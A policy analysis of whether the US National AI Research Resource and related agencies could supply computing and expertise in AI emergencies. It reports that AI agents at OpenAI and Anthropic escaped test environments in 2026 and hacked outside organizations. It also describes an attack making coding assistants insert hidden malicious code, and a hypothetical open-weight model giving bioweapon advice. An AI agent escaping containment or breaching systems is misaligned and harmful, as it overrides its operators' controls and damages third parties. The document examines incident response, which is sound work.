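# The US National AI Research Resource as Standby Computing and Expertise for AI Emergencies

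## What the National AI Research Resource is and who runs it

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US program, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), that gives researchers and teachers free access to computing, AI models, data and technical help. The government might also be able to use it for urgent analysis when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and officials need technical answers within hours to weeks. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to give NAIRR itself that job, so any assessment of the idea has to draw on how NAIRR works and on what people have said about research computing in other emergencies.

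NAIRR is closer to a sharing arrangement than to a single government supercomputer. Some of the machines are in university computing centers and others belong to companies such as Microsoft, and their owners still run them. A researcher whose application succeeds gets an allocation, which is a fixed amount of computing time or credit on these machines for one project and a set period.

### From a 2020 law to a 2024 pilot

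Congress began the process with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. A provision now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code instructed the director of NSF, together with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to set up a task force of 12 experts, drawn equally from government, universities and private organizations. The task force was to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible and advisable and to draw up a plan for it, but the Act did not create the resource itself. Congress defined the resource as "a system that provides researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" with computing, data and support. The plan had to cover nine topics, including governance, access controls, privacy and long-term funding. Emergency use was not among them, which is a little surprising because Congress required the task force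 to consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

The NAIRR Task Force started work in June 2021, held 11 public meetings and heard from 65 experts. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), it described the problem as an "access divide". Frontier AI research needs a great deal of data and computing power, and few people outside rich companies and universities have either. The members hoped wider access would help with AI auditing, testing and safety, among other fields, but they had research in mind and described the users as students, startups and scientists.

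The task force proposed a design that has lasted. One federal agency would serve as the resource's administrative home, a steering committee of agencies would set its direction, and an independent operating body would handle the daily work. Federal agencies would choose and fund partner organizations to supply computing as a service, so the operating body would not run all the hardware itself. The task force also suggested running a quick pilot while the full system was built more slowly, then dissolved in April 2023, as the law required.

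President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch the proposed pilot. On November 7 NSF brought agencies, universities and companies together to design it. NSF's launch announcement of January 24, 2024, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, called the pilot a proof of concept that should attract the investment needed for a full NAIRR. The first machines on offer included Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Frontera at the Texas Advanced Computing Center and a set of experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory (Taylor 2024, *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*). NSF planned a two-year program, according to IAPP's report at the time, *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*, but the pilot has now run for almost three years. Since September 2026 NSF has been handing it over to a more permanent organization,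 the NAIRR Operations Center.

### Goals and focus areas

The task force proposed four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. NSF has since reworded them, and NAIRR is now supposed to accelerate AI and AI-powered discovery, to expand the AI workforce and train new researchers and teachers, and to increase the capacity and use of public and private AI resources. The fourth goal is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust." Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Investigators would want expertise in it, among other skills, after an AI system caused harm.

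Researchers have used NAIRR for this kind of work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that built a tool called MalInstructCoder. The team wanted to know whether an attacker could make an AI coding assistant insert malicious code while its output still looked normal. They found that this was possible, identifying a kind of attack that targets the AI system rather than the software it writes. At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric project uses NAIRR resources and the DeltaAI cluster to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Both projects use methods close to those that crisis analysis would require to find out what a system did, whether it can do so again and what would stop it. But they are ordinary research projects on ordinary schedules, and NSF describes them alongside projects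 on crop pests, cervical cancer and the untying of knots.

NSF divides operations into four focus areas. It leads three of them. NAIRR for Research runs the allocations that most people mean when they talk about NAIRR. NAIRR Data and Models works on making datasets, software and models function together across different machines, and NAIRR Classroom supports courses and training. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health jointly lead the remaining area, NAIRR Secure, which explores protected computing for research on controlled data such as medical records. (At launch the research area had the name NAIRR Open, and NAIRR Software stood where Data and Models is now.)

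### Who decides and who owns the machines

The NAIRR Pilot has a steering committee with a representative from each federal agency that contributes resources, according to its governance page. The committee advises a program management office, appoints members to it and reviews its work. The office recruits partners and writes the policies on allocations and awards. NSF's solicitation for the operations center, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), places this office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds research computing. Other agencies may send staff to the program management office. NSF also described the governance as "light-weight," which seems fair for a group of organizations that mostly volunteered.

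Three working groups under the program office have done the daily work of the pilot. One manages requests and allocations, another runs the website, and the third helps users find the right machine and get started on it. NSF funds the teams behind these groups through grants and cooperative agreements. Under a cooperative agreement, the agency stays involved after it awards the money.

Resource providers are the public or private organizations that operate the computers and services. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants, lists the federally supported machines. Nearly all of them belong to university centers: the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Purdue, the Pittsburgh and San Diego supercomputer centers, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, Indiana and Texas A&M. Each provider has its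 own staff and, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its own privacy and security arrangements. Anyone who wanted to redirect NAIRR quickly would therefore have to deal with about a dozen separate operators.

### What the partners give

Thirteen federal agencies contribute besides NSF. The table follows NSF's own description of their contributions.

| Agency | Contribution |
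|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Supercomputer time, experimental AI hardware, training and expertise |
| National Institutes of Health | Computing and data platforms, biomedical datasets |
| Department of Defense | Expertise in managing and allocating computing, a toolkit for responsible AI |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | Open-source tools, some for resisting adversarial attacks on AI |
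| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Expertise in AI risk management, testing and evaluation |
| Food and Drug Administration | Test methods, datasets and evaluation methods for AI |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Expertise and lessons from AI in health care |
| NASA | Datasets, tutorials and expertise in large general-purpose models |
| Department of Education | Education statistics, expertise in model development |
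| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Open datasets |
| Department of Agriculture | The 2022 Census of Agriculture |
| US Geological Survey | Datasets for building AI models |
| Patent and Trademark Office | Datasets for AI training, support for public challenges |

Only the first two offer any computing, and the list is out of date. The Energy Department's entry still includes time on Summit, which Michael and Middelkoop no longer included in September 2025. Most of the other agencies provide data, which would be of little use in an emergency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is more relevant because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, but the institute's role in NAIRR is to advise on good practice.

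Companies and nonprofits mostly contribute computing credits, software, model access or staff time instead of money. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged the largest amounts that NSF lists. Some offers cover subjects related to AI emergencies. OpenAI promised credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for testing safety and trust, and Google offered to partner on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Cerebras, which builds AI computers, also offered its data scientists' and AI researchers' time.

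These gifts tend to be limited in purpose and size. Anthropic's, for instance, was access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change. Partners can also stop giving. Michael and Middelkoop marked the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause," and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) still listed all three that way in January 2026, without explaining why.

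NSF's documents give different numbers of partners, and much of the difference is growth. At launch NSF named ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Bates, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, an NSF article from the pilot's early period, gave 12 agencies. NSF's main page now lists 13, including the Department of Education, the Food and Drug Administration and the Geological Survey, which were not on the launch list. The 2025 solicitation gives "14 other" agencies, probably because someone counted NSF itself. The outside partners rose to 28, with Groq, a chip company, and Lexset, a maker of synthetic-data software, among the newcomers. When NSF announced the operations center in 2026, it wrote only of "over 25."

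The figures for users also differ, in this case because the San Diego Supercomputer Center's number includes people who teach with NAIRR and NSF's doesn't. In that announcement NSF counted over 800 research projects since 2024, while *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the center's own account, gave approximately 900 research teams and educators. The two figures are compatible, and by either one the program has roughly doubled since mid-2025, when NSF put the total at over 400 teams and educators.

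### How a request becomes a working account

A university group that wants to test an openly available AI model for hidden flaws, but has too few GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run), can apply to the pilot. Its members must work at an eligible organization in the United States, although most machines don't require US citizenship. The pilot's FAQ listed federal agencies and federally funded laboratories as eligible, along with universities, nonprofits and small businesses with federal grants. A government team could therefore apply too, at least in principle, but it would join the same queue as other users.

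The group writes a proposal of up to three pages that states the scientific goal, estimates the computing and storage needed, says what help the team will need and shows that the team can do the work. Reviewers take the estimate seriously. In one request that Michael and Middelkoop held up as excellent, the applicants reported from earlier work that a single training run took about 500 GPU-hours, laid out 200 runs across four tasks and arrived at 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on a second type of chip. They also showed how training time changed as they added GPUs. Few people could write such an estimate on the first day of an emergency, when nobody yet knows which experiments will matter.

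The pilot accepts proposals at any time but reviews them in monthly batches, with the 15th as a soft deadline. At least two reviewers assess whether each project fits the focus areas, is feasible and ready to start, and needs NAIRR. They also check whether the team has the necessary experience and whether the proposal's figures make sense.

Proposals that pass go to a matching committee with a representative from every resource provider. The committee decides which machine the project will use and may change how much computing it gets. Requests have no fixed ceiling. If the first-choice machine is too full, the committee moves the project to another. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the committee to hide their proposal from the private partners, which could matter to anyone studying a partner's product.

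According to the pilot's FAQ, a request submitted by the 15th of one month typically gets a decision by the end of the next. A proposal sent on June 15 should get a decision by July 31, 46 days later. One sent on June 16 may wait for the July batch and get a decision by August 31, 76 days later, which is consistent with the three-month maximum that Dahan and colleagues gave. The provider then needs another one to three weeks to set up the accounts, so getting from submission to a working login should take about eight to fourteen weeks.

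Start-up projects, which the pilot added in 2025, are a faster route. Applicants submit an online form and at most one extra page, and the review takes no more than two weeks. Users get a capped allocation on a single resource for up to three months. Neither guide gives a separate setup time for start-up projects, but if it is the same as for full projects, users would start work three to five weeks after applying. Michael and Middelkoop also mentioned an accelerated review for expansion awards, but didn't say how long it takes. A team that already has an allocation can request a supplement through a process much like the original application.

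The quickest published route takes weeks, but an AI emergency may leave only hours or days to respond. Most of those weeks go to review and matching. These steps are set by policy, so the pilot's managers could presumably shorten them. One model is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which pooled public and private supercomputers for pandemic research in 2020. NSF has funded a project to bring the consortium's policies, procedures and tools into NAIRR's allocation process. The award's abstract, as reproduced on the grant-search site FindGrants, is about efficient review and partnership and contains nothing about keeping NAIRR ready for another emergency.

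Two other rules would hinder crisis work. First, all project results must be open and publishable, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its own staff. The pilot also posts the name of each lead researcher with a summary of the project. Second, NAIRR does not pay for anyone's time. Applicants are expected to bring existing funding for the research itself, so an allocation alone would not put analysts to work.

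### What the operations center will and will not do

NSF published its solicitation for the operations center in September 2025 and a year later chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which works with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is a cooperative agreement worth $35 million over five years. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego center, also directs the operations center. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas center, sat on the task force that wrote the original plan.

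Bruch described the new organization as NAIRR's operational backbone. Its staff will coordinate the resource providers, connect computing with data, models and software, build a single national website for requests, and offer support and training. They will also set up a forum where users elect their own chair and board. Under the solicitation, the center must also set security requirements for users, partners and resources while maintaining the openness expected in academic research.

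Much of this has yet to happen. Under NSF's milestones, the center has three months to deliver a detailed plan for its first two years. Within 12 months it must replace the pilot's website and propose how it will take over allocations and user support. The whole transition should be complete within 24 months, when NSF will review the center's performance. Counted from September 2026, those 24 months end in September 2028, so the existing pilot teams could be handling requests well into that year. An emergency procedure would be easier to write into these plans now than to add later, but NSF did not ask for one. NSF suggested measuring success by numbers of users, geographic reach, discoveries, patents, startups and conference papers, but not by how fast NAIRR can respond to anything urgent.

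NSF explicitly says it will not pay the center to carry out its own research projects or to buy or operate the main hardware researchers work on, although the center may run minor supporting equipment. The center also may not hold the competitions that select and fund new resources; the agencies run those themselves. The San Diego and Texas centers run supercomputers that NAIRR users share, but they do so as resource providers.

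These limits make sense for an organization that helps other people do research. They also leave the operations center with no computers of its own to lend in an emergency and no budget for a team of investigators. Its staff would know which provider had a suitable machine and whom to call there, but the provider would still have to agree, and someone else would have to do the analysis.

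## What an AI emergency would require from outside computers and experts

How much NAIRR could help in an AI emergency depends on what has gone wrong. Spare GPUs would matter a great deal if officials needed to run a model thousands of times, but no amount of computing would help if they mainly needed a company's internal records. Emergencies could take at least three forms: an AI agent might leave its test environment and break into other systems, a widely downloaded model might turn out to give dangerous help, or an AI system might discover something that weakens security already in use. In 2026, agents did break out and AI companies did report such a discovery. For downloaded models, the nearest thing to an example that year was the government's routine testing.

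### An agent that leaves its test environment

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending requests over a network. Developers test agents in closed environments, but agents sometimes escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents at both companies did so in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organizations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

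In a case like this, officials need to know within hours whether the agent is still active and which systems it has entered. Over the next few days, the victims need to know what it took, changed or left behind, such as a copy of itself. Finding out why the incident happened, and whether it could happen again, may take weeks. The early answers are in logs that belong to the developer and the victims, so an outside supercomputer would add little at first. It becomes useful once investigators try to reproduce the incident. For that they need the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the software around the agent and a copy of the test environment.

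Neither company appears to have called in a university computing center, and no academic role in the technical work is publicly known. The European Commission's experience suggests that information was scarcer than computing. In October it asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Enforcing a law is slower than handling an emergency, but the Commission was still asking basic questions about the breaches months after the first disclosure, and only the companies and their victims could answer them.

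In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where older federal documents use "AI". It advises developers to rehearse for incidents, preserve and analyze evidence, check their containment before they restart an agent, and notify the government. It also advises them to partner with independent external auditors and evaluators as part of their preparation. This is probably the clearest role for outsiders in current federal guidance, although the developer would choose which ones to work with.

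The guidance applies when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's controls. It excludes actions that an attacker directed. It would therefore not cover a model that gives dangerous help on request.

### A downloaded model that gives dangerous help

A company can shut off a model on its own service within hours, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because thousands of people may already have copies and some will have modified them.

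Suppose someone reports that a popular open-weight model gives working advice on making a biological weapon. Officials would first need to know whether the advice is correct and whether it goes beyond what a determined person could find elsewhere. They would want a preliminary answer within days, because the websites that distribute the model would have to decide whether to take it down. Over the following weeks, they would also need to know how reliably the model gives the advice, which modified versions share the problem, and whether any proposed fix survives further tampering. Even a good fix would reach only the people who install it, so officials may also need other measures, such as tighter checks on the sale of dangerous materials.

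This work requires computing and subject experts who can judge the answers. It doesn't require the developer's cooperation, because the weights are already public. NAIRR's machines would be technically easier to use in this emergency than in the other two, but the dangerous answers would still have to be handled safely.

No emergency of this kind seems to have occurred in 2026, but the government did similar testing. In April, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and NIST's list of the center's news includes an August item on GLM-5.3. Government staff did these evaluations on a fairly normal schedule. The methods are still developing, and CAISI is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do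 without it.

### A discovery that weakens security in use

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery of this type. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat.

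Officials who receive such a report have to establish whether the discovery is correct, which systems depend on the weakened method, how much an attack would cost and how soon someone else might find it. They need a first judgment within days, or perhaps a couple of weeks, to decide whom to warn. Repairs take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI are replacing their own vulnerable cryptography several years earlier than planned, and they still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

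Most of this is work for cryptographers. Some computing might help them estimate the cost of an attack, and they would need the model only to find out whether it could repeat or extend the discovery.

The technical work that has become public came from the companies and federal agencies. On December 2 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA announced their assessment, reached "in consultation with these technology companies", that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster. A day later NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed research results from Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST may have meant Anthropic's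 separate papers on lattice cryptography, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the weaknesses.

NIST also called on "the cryptography community" to join it in re-evaluating its projections. That community is largely academic, so universities have a part in the response, but only after the first assessment. The companies could hardly have asked for a broad academic review earlier while keeping the findings secret. They could more realistically have consulted a few trusted cryptographers, who wouldn't have needed a NAIRR allocation.

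### The tasks and what each one takes

The three emergencies share six technical tasks, though not every emergency involves all of them.

| Task | Model weights | Much computing | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model | Yes, or remote access from the developer | No | The original software and test environment |
| Testing it at scale | Yes, or remote access from the developer | Yes | People who can design tests and judge the results |
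| Reading logs | No | Rarely | The logs themselves and security specialists |
| Examining its internals | Yes | Sometimes | Interpretability researchers |
| Checking a proposed fix | Usually | Usually | The original tests, plus people trying to defeat the fix |
| Advising officials | No | No | Skilled people only |

Rerunning a model a few times takes little computing power by supercomputing standards, although a large model needs several powerful GPUs just to load. But dangerous behavior may be rare, and finding it could take many more runs. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, investigators would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If each run took an hour, they would have to keep about 180 going at all times to finish within a week.

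Checking a fix can take just as much work. If the repaired agent completed 30,000 runs without misbehaving, investigators could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about one in 10,000. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the fix. Passing random runs wouldn't be enough, because someone deliberately trying to defeat the fix might find a weakness that those runs missed.

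Outside computing is less useful for investigating a closed model, such as Claude or OpenAI's models, than the table might suggest. If the developer gives investigators remote access, the model runs on the developer's own machines, so investigators have little need for NAIRR's GPUs. The GPUs become important if the developer hands over the weights, which it would be very reluctant to do, or if investigators have good reason not to depend on the developer's systems. Remote access may not let researchers examine the model's internals, and a company under investigation would control what they could see.

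Some of the most urgent tasks require little computing. In the first hours after an agent escapes, a dozen people who can read logs and know how agents behave would be more useful than a supercomputer.

### Who would lead in Washington

No single agency would obviously lead in all three cases. CISA would naturally lead when an agent breaks into civilian systems, because it already helps their owners respond to attacks. CAISI would be better placed to study the agent itself. When the government set up CAISI in 2025, the Commerce Department described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and collaborative research (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). CAISI would probably also lead the testing of a dangerous open-weight model. In the cryptography case, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director took charge, and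 NIST handled the standards.

The Energy Department's national laboratories would be more likely to support one of these agencies than to lead. They have supercomputers and scientists with security clearances who could judge, for example, whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons was accurate.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has a short section on incident response. It recommends that NIST, including CAISI, work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams. One example is "fly-away kits", the portable gear that responders take to a site. The section also calls for changing CISA's response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult CAISI and their own chief AI officers, and it encourages sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. It names industry as the partner and leaves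 out universities. The plan supports NAIRR in a different section, as a way to give researchers access to computing.

Agencies have started to carry this out. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST announced two lines of work in its presentation *AI Incident Management*. One updates existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. The other will produce recommendations for incidents of misuse and malfunction, particularly those that affect national security or public safety. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to the agency's November summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the summary still listed as future work clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that build models, the organizations that deploy them and the people who use them.

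### What CAISI can do now

CAISI has a large role for a small organization. In November 2026 the government division was "tiny" and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Chris Fall had resigned as its head in July after three months, with no reason made public (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although many documents still use CAISI.

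The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million and considered that too little for the readiness work the Action Plan assigns to the center. By comparison, the award for the NAIRR Operations Center averages $7 million a year and pays only for coordination. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

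The center's computing capacity is harder to assess. It has tested several large open-weight models, so it must own or rent enough machines for that. Suddenly having to do tens of thousands of agent runs would take much more computing. CAISI's $15 million has to cover staff and everything else, so the center would probably have to borrow computing or find emergency money to rent it.

Access to closed models depends on developers' consent. In August 2024 the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before and after release. A later presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not made it public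 when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies have agreed to give the government the same access after an accident, when companies would have more to lose by cooperating.

According to NIST, CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and another agreement that commits it to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems that the government may buy. Neither agreement seems designed for emergencies.

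Using academics through CAISI would also raise questions about independence and openness. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In June, Senator Ted Budd had asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations, according to Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The news item on GLM-5.3 suggests that the halt may be only partial. Still, university researchers who expect to publish their results might hesitate to work for a center that often doesn't publish its own.

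### What preparedness studies say about outside help

The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, examined US preparedness for AI risks (CNAS, November 2025). It treated incident response as one of three capacities the government needs, along with awareness of what is happening in AI and the ability to change policy quickly. It also found that technical expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" and that the government was trying to catch up. This concentration is a strong reason to look for experts outside government but a weaker reason to look in universities, since the companies have most of the people who know how the largest models behave.

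Practical preparation is also limited. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs exercises in which participants talk through an imagined AI failure. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that officials are using to decide whether a politically explosive video is fake. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation at the NIST workshop, concluded that few organizations are ready to respond to AI failures. Exercises like this are inexpensive, need no supercomputer, and would show officials which outside experts they don't know how to reach.

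When the government uses outside help, it mostly arranges for people rather than computing. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI experts to apply for federal jobs or become guest researchers. At Carnegie Mellon University, Violet Turri has studied how organizations document AI incidents, with funding from the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. She presented the work at the same workshop in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026). Her project shows that a university can do AI incident work for a security agency, but it began with a contract and a sponsor already in place, which academics first called during an emergency would not have.

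## The case that research computing can be redirected within days

In March 2020, researchers got free emergency time on some of the world's fastest supercomputers through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, without a contract or sponsor already in place. The consortium's founders went from their first conversations to a running project in fifteen days. Many of the same computing centers now serve NAIRR, and this history is the best evidence for the claim that NAIRR could do the same in an AI emergency.

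### From first talks to a running project

Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped organize the consortium, describe its formation almost day by day in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. IBM and others in supercomputing began discussing how to help on March 11 and 12. Dario Gil, then director of IBM Research, wanted to pool supercomputers and connect their owners with COVID-19 researchers. Over the weekend his colleague Michael Rosenfield took the idea to the Energy Department's national laboratories, and by Monday, March 16, the group had a plan.

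On March 17 Gil approached Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios asked Jake Taylor, a physicist on the office's staff, to set up the partnership with Rosenfield. He also brought in Paul Dabbar, the under secretary for science at the Energy Department, which ran the two most powerful supercomputers in the world.

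Taylor described the next few days in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities* (2020). By Wednesday night he had a short plan and aimed to launch by Monday. On Thursday he negotiated with the Energy Department, NSF and NASA over the use of government machines and recruited companies. Manish Parashar, who headed NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, recommended an NSF system that already handled requests for supercomputer time. Its operators had a complete submission and review process ready by Sunday, March 22, when President Trump announced the consortium. The website opened on Monday. The first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26.

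Researchers had submitted 100 proposals by May 9, and 50 projects were active by May 15, according to a later Department of Energy presentation.

NAIRR would probably need less than fifteen days, since the founders spent most of that time recruiting members and building a website, and NAIRR already has partners and a website. The two days between the first proposal and the first project are a closer comparison, although that is a single case and may not have been typical.

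On March 5, almost a week before IBM's first discussions, NSF independently published a letter offering COVID-19 researchers the use of the supercomputers it funds. They included Frontera at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which later became one of the NAIRR pilot's first machines.

### Why it took so little time

The founders had each member organization agree to a statement of intent instead of a formal contract, according to Brase and colleagues. Members would provide computing and expertise free to COVID-19 researchers and take part at their own risk, without liability to one another. They also disclaimed any intent to influence or restrict each other. Taylor had previously helped build a quantum industry consortium, which took three years. He credited the light agreements with letting this one "start in days, rather than years."

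Researchers still had to sign the agreements that each machine's owner normally required. Taylor said the consortium picked out promising projects and fast-tracked them into each partner's existing process, leaving the partner to deal with the researchers directly. The organizers expected this step to be slow because it was the only one that required signed agreements. But staff at the computing centers gave the COVID-19 requests priority and usually opened accounts within a day or two.

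Reusing an existing request system also saved time. NSF's XRAS software already processed nearly 2,000 requests a year for an earlier program that shared supercomputers among researchers. Hart and colleagues (2024), who work on the software, wrote in *XRAS at 10 Years* that the team adapted the existing system and procedures for the consortium in one weekend. Applicants wrote no more than three pages. Taylor recalled that the leaders wanted projects that could have an effect within six months.

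Each request went first to a review panel of scientists, who judged whether the work could help the COVID-19 response, whether the method was feasible and whether it needed a supercomputer. They also considered the team's experience and its estimate of the computing required. If they recommended the project, a matching panel of representatives of the computer owners found a suitable machine. With this split, no one had to both judge the biology and know which supercomputer had room.

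Taylor's office had spent the previous years updating a national supercomputing strategy with many of the same agencies and companies, and he thought the trust from that work made it possible to respond so quickly. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint, attributed the speed largely to existing investments and a shared sense of urgency.

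Computer scientists outside the effort were less satisfied. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper from the academic Computing Community Consortium, acknowledged the value of the supercomputers but objected that the effort was ad hoc and took a lot of work to set up and run. It warned that in a pandemic, "any delay can be critical." The White House blueprint proposed a permanent reserve for similar reasons.

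### What the members provided and what researchers did with it

The consortium began with 16 systems and more than 330 petaflops, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020). A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Other countries soon joined, and by July 2020 the members included the operators of Fugaku, a Japanese machine that had just become the world's fastest, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). Eventually 43 members offered access to more than 600 petaflops and over 50,000 GPUs.

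These numbers are the total capacity of the members' machines. The consortium never had 600 petaflops to itself, and the organizers apparently didn't know how much it used, because they had no time to connect all the machines to a common accounting system. Brase and colleagues listed the missing usage data among their lessons. The consortium therefore shows that owners will open large machines quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how large a share they will give up, or for how long.

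Reviewers considered more than 200 proposals, and the consortium supported more than 115 projects. One project addressed hospitals' fear of running out of ventilators. Two patients can share a ventilator, but this is dangerous if their lungs resist airflow differently. Amanda Randles and her team at Duke University used Microsoft's cloud to simulate airflow through a ventilator, aiming to make sharing possible for such patients. Brase and colleagues reported that the computing enabled the team to ask the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorization, but they did not report whether any hospital used the result.

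Other projects were much further from treating patients. Harel Weinstein's group at Weill Cornell Medical College used a supercomputer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to simulate how the virus interacts with membranes, and the simulations suggested new drug targets. This was useful basic science, but drug developers would still have needed to find a compound that acted on one of those targets and test it in patients.

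The project most relevant to AI emergencies may be a model of COVID-19 transmission that John Davis and his team built at the University of California, San Diego. It forecast deaths and the need for hospital and intensive care beds in each county, and California's public health department carried it on its website. This is close to what officials would want from crisis analysis, because the forecasts addressed a practical question and reached the agency that needed them. The team ran the model at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which now leads the NAIRR Operations Center.

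### The organizers' mixed verdict

Few of the projects were so directly connected to the response. Brase and colleagues counted more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021, yet concluded that "direct and near-term impact on the course of the pandemic has been mixed." The projects closest to patients, which should have helped soonest, were generally less successful than those in basic science and early drug development.

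They suggested several reasons. Groups that worked on patient care tended to have less experience with supercomputers. Patient data was hard to obtain, and its use was restricted. The projects also lacked connections to front-line medical and response efforts. The organizers thought they should have worked earlier with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and medical providers, ideally under agreements negotiated in advance. They also wished they had arranged authorization beforehand to use the government's own supercomputers.

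This verdict is fairly candid for people who have every reason to be proud of the consortium they built. It also means the consortium is much better evidence that researchers can get computers quickly than that they can produce answers quickly. A pandemic lasts long enough for research started in its first month to matter in its second year, but officials dealing with an AI emergency might have to make their decisions before such research produced anything.

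### The same computing centers without the largest machines

The argument is that NAIRR resembles the consortium in that it depends on the same host institutions, takes requests through the same kind of system and has the same public-private structure. If all three similarities hold, its managers should be able to redirect it at least as fast as the consortium's founders redirected supercomputers in 2020.

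Six of the seven university centers that run NAIRR's federally supported machines (Illinois, Indiana, Pittsburgh, Purdue, San Diego and Texas, but not Texas A&M) appear on the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *Who We Are* page. Some of the people also carried over. Dan Stanzione of the Texas center sat on the consortium's executive board, and the NSF office that Parashar headed in 2020 now houses NAIRR's program management office.

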